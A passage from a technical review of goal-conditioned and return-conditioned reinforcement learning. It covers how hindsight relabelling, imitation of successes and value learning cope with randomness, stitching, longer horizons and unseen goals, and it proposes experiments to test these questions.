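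A cleaner test changes only how the method handles randomness. Schramm and colleagues came closest with USHER, which did better than HER in noisy environments but only matched it on deterministic robot-arm tasks. This supports the view that HER does well partly because its usual tasks involve little randomness. None of these noise studies includes an equally clean experiment for GCSL.

### Robots and language models at work

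Recent robot systems often label an attempt as a success or failure without changing its goal. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to predict future video as well as choose actions. Its method, DEWO, imitates actions only from successful attempts but also uses failures to improve the video predictions.

One experiment used two kinds of robot hand, which had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a basket. Each object started in one of nine positions. The robot attempted each combination of hand, object and position ten times before training and ten times after each of two rounds of training, for a total of 2,160 trials. The overall success rate rose from 20.6% before training to 28.9% after the second round. All of the improvement came from the 29 combinations in which the robot had succeeded at least once before training, where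 the success rate rose from 51.0% to 71.7%. In the other 43 combinations, the robot failed in all 860 later trials.

Brun and Sun's theory predicts this weakness when training on one fixed task, since an agent cannot imitate successes it has never had. With goal relabelling, the robot could still learn something from those failures, such as how to move a bottle to wherever it ended up, but that might not help it reach the basket.

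RECAP, the method that trains robots with advantage labels, was less successful in DEWO's simulated tests. Each test used five tasks that need dexterous hands, with 150 trials per task. With RECAP, one model's success rate barely changed, from 69.5% to 69.6%, and another's fell from 80.7% to 76.8%. DEWO raised the second model's rate to 82.3%, a gain that could be due to chance, but it raised a third model's from 64.5% to 81.2%. Zhan and colleagues were comparing RECAP with DEWO, their own method, so these results are weaker evidence against RECAP than an independent comparison would be. They still suggest that RECAP's large gains at making espresso and folding laundry may not carry over to every kind of robot.

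In the language-model agent runs that AgentHER relabels, chance comes from other people and from websites that change. An agent might book a table only because someone had just cancelled, and the run would still be correctly labelled as an example of how to book a table at that restaurant. AgentHER's two judges should catch false labels, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often the same steps would work. Repeating the steps on different days would test for luck more directly.

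### Reacting to what happened

Srivastava and colleagues suggest another reason why upside-down RL and HER succeed in mildly stochastic environments. The agent sees the state and reward that each action produced, so it can choose its next action to recover from an unlucky transition. They did not test this explanation.

A small example shows how much this could matter. A robot has to move ten squares along a corridor, and each step forward has a 10% chance of slipping and leaving it where it was. If it commits in advance to exactly ten steps, it arrives only if none of them slips, which happens 35% of the time. If it checks its position before each step and has time for fifteen steps, it arrives 99.8% of the time. A policy trained only on lucky runs without slips would still learn to go forward from every square, so it would do as well as one trained on typical runs.

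The agent gets no such second chance in the gambling environment. TakeCover may be more like the corridor, because the agent cannot predict where the next fireball will come from but can see it and move. Luck then affects which situation the agent faces more than it affects whether a given dodge works.

DEWO measures how long recovery remains possible after an attempt starts to fail. In simulation, Zhan and colleagues return to successive moments in a failed attempt and let the robot try again several times from each. At some moments a few of the new tries succeed, and shortly afterwards none do. They use these turning points to select training data, but the same procedure could show how much bad luck an agent can correct. The procedure tests only the current policy, with a limited number of tries, so a run of failures doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

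An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the noise fixed and making the agent commit to several actions at a time. If relabelling works despite noise because the agent can react to it, lengthening these commitments should reduce performance more in a noisy environment than in a deterministic one. The noise experiments above varied the amount of noise but not how often the agent could respond to it.

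## Generalising to goals, returns and paths absent from the data

Most of the theory so far concerns outcomes that the agent has already achieved from the state it is in. People also want a trained agent to do things that no recorded trajectory did. There are at least four ways to go beyond the data:

| Demand | What the recorded trajectories show | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Trips to many places in a building | A trip to a place that no trajectory visited |
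| Stitching | Trips from the garage to the hall, and others from the hall to the kitchen | A trip from the garage to the kitchen |
| Longer horizon | Trips of up to 10 metres in every part of the building | A trip of 40 metres |
| Higher return | Runs that collect one key | A run that collects two |

The demands overlap, because a long trip usually also connects places that no single trajectory in the data connects. But a method can meet one demand and fail another.

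Relabelling seems to help most with new goals. When HER solved the bit-flipping task with 50 bits, the agent had never trained on nearly every target it was tested on. *Hindsight policy gradients* gives the hope of handling unseen goals as a main reason to train one policy for many goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits much of HER's success to the greater variety of start-goal pairs that relabelling creates. But if the new goal always comes from the same trajectory as the state, relabelling never pairs a state with a goal that only other trajectories reached.

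### Why imitation does not stitch

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the consequence with three states and no randomness in the environment. State s₂ is a junction where a good action pays 1 and a bad action pays 0. Each recorded trajectory lasts two steps and belongs to one of two groups:

- Trajectories from s₀ choose their first action at random. One of the two actions leads to the junction, where these trajectories always take the bad action.
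- Trajectories from s₁ go to the junction and take the good action.

An agent that starts at s₀ could earn 1 by going to the junction and taking the good action. The data contain both moves, but never in the same trajectory. If a user asks for a return of 1, the imitator has no example to copy, because no trajectory from s₀ earned 1. If the user asks for 0, the imitator goes to the junction half the time and then takes the bad action, as did every trajectory that passed through the junction and earned 0. More data of the same kind would not change this.

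A user who understood the problem could ask for a return of 0 at s₀ and a return of 1 at the junction, and would succeed half the time. Even this fails with Decision Transformer, because it conditions on the whole history, and in the data every agent that reached the junction from s₀ took the bad action.

Q-learning does not have this problem because it updates on single transitions. The good action at the junction has a value of 1, so the target for moving from s₀ to the junction is 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even though the two transitions come from different trajectories.

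Suppose the prize is a goal state instead of a reward. No trajectory that moved from s₀ to the junction reached the prize, so if HER relabels only with later states of the same trajectory, it never pairs that move with the prize as its goal. In a table of Q-values, the entry for that move and goal would keep its initial value. To stitch trajectories together, HER needs copies of the transitions with their original goals or with goals drawn from other trajectories.

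### How much data a rare return needs

Imitation can also fail in practice when the data do contain the right trajectories, if those trajectories are very rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure this with return coverage α, the share of recorded trajectories that achieved the return the user will ask for. (Their theorem on limited data requires this share to be at least α from every state.)

Their example is again deterministic. The agent first chooses between two branches, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. On the better branch, a good action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, a good action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. On either branch, one bad action stops all further reward.

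A return of 3 takes three good actions on the better branch, with a chance of about 0.1³ = 0.001, and six on the worse branch, with a chance of about 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Most trajectories that returned 3 therefore took the worse branch, and an agent asked for 3 will usually take it too. This holds for every whole-number return that both branches can produce. Only a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps, shows that a trajectory took the better branch, and at most one trajectory in 10^(H/2) has such a return. With 20 steps, the agent would need around ten billion trajectories to see one.

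Q-learning only requires the data to include each kind of transition. About one trajectory in 20 contains the good action on the better branch, so 100 trajectories would almost certainly include it. From that transition, the agent can learn that repeating the action earns 1 per step.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound how far an imperfectly trained imitator can fall below a perfect one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in return is at most

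(C / α) × H² × √(2L)

L is the average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence from the perfect imitator. C is the largest ratio between how often the perfect imitator visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of trajectories, *N*. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, and keeping it the same when requesting a return one tenth as common takes 10,000 times as much. Less data may be enough, since nobody has shown that the fourth root is necessary. Return coverage matters in nearly deterministic environments too. There, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved, a chance ε of an unusual transition can lower the return by up to ε(1/α + 2)H².

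### Tests on simulated tasks

To see whether neural networks get around these limits, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task in which a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The data were 100 random walks of 400 steps that drifted towards the top right. They compared RvS and Decision Transformer with two value-learning methods, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC, using three reward functions:

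- **Ring of fire:** 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so positive returns are very rare. Neither imitation method learned to earn a positive return.
- **Sparse:** 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The imitation methods still struggled, but less, because any positive return shows that the trajectory reached the goal.
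- **Dense:** the reward falls off gradually with distance from the goal. The imitation methods did well, though IQL did better.

The physics and the walks were the same each time, so the difference comes from how well a trajectory's return indicated whether the trajectory contained useful behaviour.

Another pair of tests used a wall and required stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories. In the easy version, copying the usual first moves brought the agent to states from which other trajectories led to the goal. RvS did almost as well there as the value-learning methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely because it conditioned on its history and kept following the trajectories it had started on. In the hard version, most trajectories from the start went the wrong way, and RvS did no better than imitating the best trajectories without return labels. Its success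 on the easy version therefore came from copying common behaviour, and the return label contributed little.

On standard benchmark datasets, the value-learning methods beat the imitation methods in most cases, by the widest margin on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. Decision Transformer did best on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. Those demonstrations were already good, and TD3+BC was very unstable on them. Value learning recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task. These results come from three training runs per method.

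Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the maze results to poor return coverage and the need for stitching. Stitching is a doubtful explanation, because a later analysis found that most pairs of start and goal in those maze tests already occur together in the data.

### Stitching as a form of generalisation

That analysis is by Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), who treat stitching as a problem of generalising to new combinations in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. Suppose two people record data. One always goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and the other always goes from 2 through 3 to 5. Pooling their actions gives a policy that turns either way at state 3, so it sometimes gets from 2 to 4. But no recorded trajectory goes from 2 to 4, however much data the two people record. Ghugare and colleagues measure the gap between an agent's performance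 on start-goal pairs that the pooled policy would produce and on those that the trajectories contain.

Supervised learning theory guarantees good results only on examples like those in training, so it gives no reason to expect success on the missing pairs. To test this, Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in six mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. RvS and Decision Transformer both struggled to travel between regions.

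Goal augmentation, their remedy, adds a second kind of relabelling:

1. Take a recorded action and a goal that its trajectory later reached.
2. Find another recorded state close to that goal, usually in a different trajectory.
3. Use a later state from that other trajectory as the new goal.

An action that led from the garage to the hall then also becomes an example of how to get from the garage to the kitchen. Augmenting half the examples improved RvS in five of the six mazes. Across ten environments, including some where the agent saw only images, performance rose by up to a factor of 2.5. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

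Ghugare and colleagues investigated why some agents succeeded on new pairs without augmentation. In a tiny environment with five states, 3 of 10 Decision Transformers completed an unseen pair. All three had learned to ignore the goal and always go up from the starting state, which happened to be correct. The other seven ignored the starting state and went right whenever they saw that goal. When the researchers changed the data so that the right action depended on the goal, all ten agents failed. In a slightly larger environment, all ten agents succeeded before the same change and none did after it. An occasional success on a new pair is weak evidence that an agent can stitch.

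Augmentation depends on knowing which states are close to each other. Two points on either side of a wall may look close, so the new goal may be unreachable. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) makes this objection and proposes that the policy instead take the probability of reaching the goal as an input and aim for the highest value. As with the advantage labels discussed earlier, using learned values gives imitation an ability that value learning has.

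### Whether larger networks close the gap

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) questions whether stitching requires Bellman updates. In large environments, trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so even Q-learning can join them only if its network treats similar states alike. A Monte Carlo method, which learns Q-values from complete trajectories, might get the same benefit from its network.

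They tested this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares. Moves are deterministic, and the results come from five training runs per method. In the Quarters task, the agent trains on moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one, and is tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, Q-learning was nearly perfect on the test, while the Monte Carlo methods fell far below their training performance. With four boxes, Q-learning's success rate on the test was 0%. A typical mistake was to carry one box towards the final quarter too early, which produced an arrangement the agent had never seen.

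In the Few-to-Many task, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. The agent can solve the test without leaving the arrangements it saw in training, and most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well on the test as in training. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both Monte Carlo and Bellman methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two kinds of update.

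That conclusion comes only from the Few-to-Many task, because the larger networks were not tried on Quarters, where the Monte Carlo methods had failed. It also doesn't contradict the finding that extra layers did not help Decision Transformer. The agents in the box experiments all collect their own data, estimate values and favour the actions with the highest values, whereas Decision Transformer imitates a fixed dataset. A larger network might make values more accurate for new pairs without making imitation any better at choosing between actions.

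### Longer horizons

An agent could learn to reach nearby goals, which are easy to practise, and then manage distant ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) say that a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for every start and goal less than a distance *c* apart makes it optimal for any start and goal.

They connect this to planning invariance, which means that the agent takes the same action whether its input is a distant goal or a waypoint on the best route there:

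π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

If the agent handles every trip of length *c* and a trip of length 2*c* has a waypoint halfway, it will set off correctly for the distant goal. The same argument then extends from 2*c* to 4*c*, and so on. Planning invariance follows if the agent picks actions using a distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The distance need not be the same in both directions, which matters for one-way doors. Some networks have this inequality built into their design.

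Real agents succeed less often each time the distance doubles, so Myers and colleagues measure η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps after a doubling. In a simulated maze, η was about 0.5 for ordinary networks that compared states by the straight-line distance between their internal representations, and about 0.8 for a network with the inequality built in. At eight times the training distance, an agent with an η of 0.5 would keep 12.5% of its success rate, and one with an η of 0.8 would keep 51%.

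Myers and colleagues call η = 0.5 a critical point because the success rate, summed over all distances, grows without limit once η reaches that value, since each doubling covers a range twice as long as the last. Still, with η at 0.5, an agent would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts at 1,024 times the training distance.

In a larger test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 metres away. Several methods had some success beyond that distance, but none generalised perfectly. The design with the built-in inequality also kept more of its success rate than a standard one in a winding corridor and with a simulated humanoid. It did worse than the standard design on Bortkiewicz and colleagues' box task. They suspect that allowing the two directions of a route to differ was an unnecessary complication, because every route in that task takes equally long both ways.

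### Returns higher than any recorded

A user can request a higher return than any in the data. For such a target, the imitation formula divides zero by zero, so the result depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues allowed target returns for RvS up to 20% above the highest recorded return, and it still failed the hard stitching test. Ghugare and colleagues built a task with two keys in which every recorded run picked up only one key, then set the target return to 2. Goal augmentation improved RvS on this task too, which suggests that RvS had lacked the ability to stitch and that raising the target return was not enough.

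In a stochastic environment, extrapolation may also lead to the wrong action. In the gambling environment, requests for the highest recorded returns lead to the big bet. A network asked for 8, which nobody has ever won, would probably follow the trend and bet. In a deterministic environment, the best returns come from good play, so following the trend is at least reasonable.

### Does sharing between outcomes average out the luck?

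The exact formulas treat each outcome separately, but a network applies what it learns about one goal or return to similar ones. This could help in a stochastic environment. If the network treats a winning bet and a losing one as similar, the good luck in one might offset the bad luck in the other.

For imitation, the gambling environment suggests that this is not enough. Suppose a network cannot tell a return of 1 from a return of −6. The 100 small bets then share a label with the 100 safe choices, and the wins and losses occur in their true proportions. An agent asked for 1 takes each option half the time and earns

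1/2 × (−2.5) + 1/2 × 1 = −0.75

This is worse than the −0.17 an exact imitator earns. Pooling the labels has removed the effect of luck, but it has also made the two options indistinguishable.

How well HER generalises depends on which failures remain in the data. In the ten-state example, the relabelled copies contain no failed jumps, so a network that treats goals alike will predict that a jump reaches any goal, including goals it has never trained on. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the related point that training on an unusual mix of states, actions or goals often works well, but hindsight samples break an assumption that this relies on. Relabelling also changes how often each next state follows the same action, as the Bayes calculation showed.

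There is some direct evidence that luck spreads in this way. On Blier and Ollivier's torus, where HER always chose the random jump, goals were points in a continuous space, so practically every test goal was new. This is an extreme environment, however, and it doesn't show what happens with milder noise. The studies of stitching and long horizons described above cannot settle the question, because their environments are deterministic. (Ghugare and colleagues call some of their datasets "stochastic", but the randomness is in the policies that collected the data.)

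The methods for improving stitching could spread errors caused by luck. Suppose a method estimates the distance between two states by averaging the number of steps taken, counting only the trajectories that arrived. In the ten-state example, every jump that landed on a given state took one step, so all ten states would seem to be one step apart. The triangle inequality would then make every longer trip through any of these states look short. Goal augmentation has a similar weakness if it treats a robot at the edge of a ditch and a robot at the bottom as being in the same place. The action that led to the edge would get credit for goals reachable only from the bottom, and the action that led to the bottom would get credit for goals reachable only from the edge.

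Little theory covers generalisation to goals, returns and paths absent from the data. The convergence results for HER and for repeated success conditioning assume finite environments and exact updates, so they do not cover a network that generalises. Russo allows for imperfect training, but only with a single success criterion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound does too, but it becomes infinite when no trajectory achieved the requested return.

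Myers and colleagues do extend their theorem to stochastic environments, by averaging distances over the possible next states. Their proof assumes that the agent is already optimal for nearby goals, which is exactly what luck can prevent. An average distance can also rank actions wrongly. If distance is minus the logarithm of the chance of arriving, a state with a 40% chance is at distance 0.92. An action that leads with equal probability to a 90% chance or a 10% chance has an average distance of 1.20, so it looks worse, although it succeeds 50% of the time. (This leaves out the cost of the first step, which their definition adds.)

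### Experiments that would decide the matter

Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid would be a good place to test whether networks average out the overestimates caused by lucky outcomes or spread them to other goals. Three boxes in a four-by-four room have only 560 arrangements, so an experimenter could calculate the true Q-values exactly. They could add an action that throws a box to a random square, train HER on some goals, and compare its estimates for that action with the true values. The network is spreading the overestimate if it is as large for goals left out of training as for the others, and averaging it out if it shrinks as the network shares more between goals. Repeating the training with goals chosen independently of what happened next would separate hindsight bias from ordinary errors of generalisation.

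To test imitation, one could give the gambling environment many closely spaced payoffs, leave a band of returns out of the data, and ask the agent for a return in that band. The imitation formula, fitted to the returns on either side, predicts how often the agent should gamble. A network that gambles less than this at every dataset size would be correcting for luck in a way the theory does not predict.

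To test long horizons, the experimenter could train the four-legged robot on short trips with random slips, adjusting the amount of training until two designs did equally well up to 10 metres, and then compare them at 20 and 40 metres. If the design with the triangle inequality lost its lead at these longer distances as slips became more frequent, that would suggest it was combining shortcuts that had worked only by luck.
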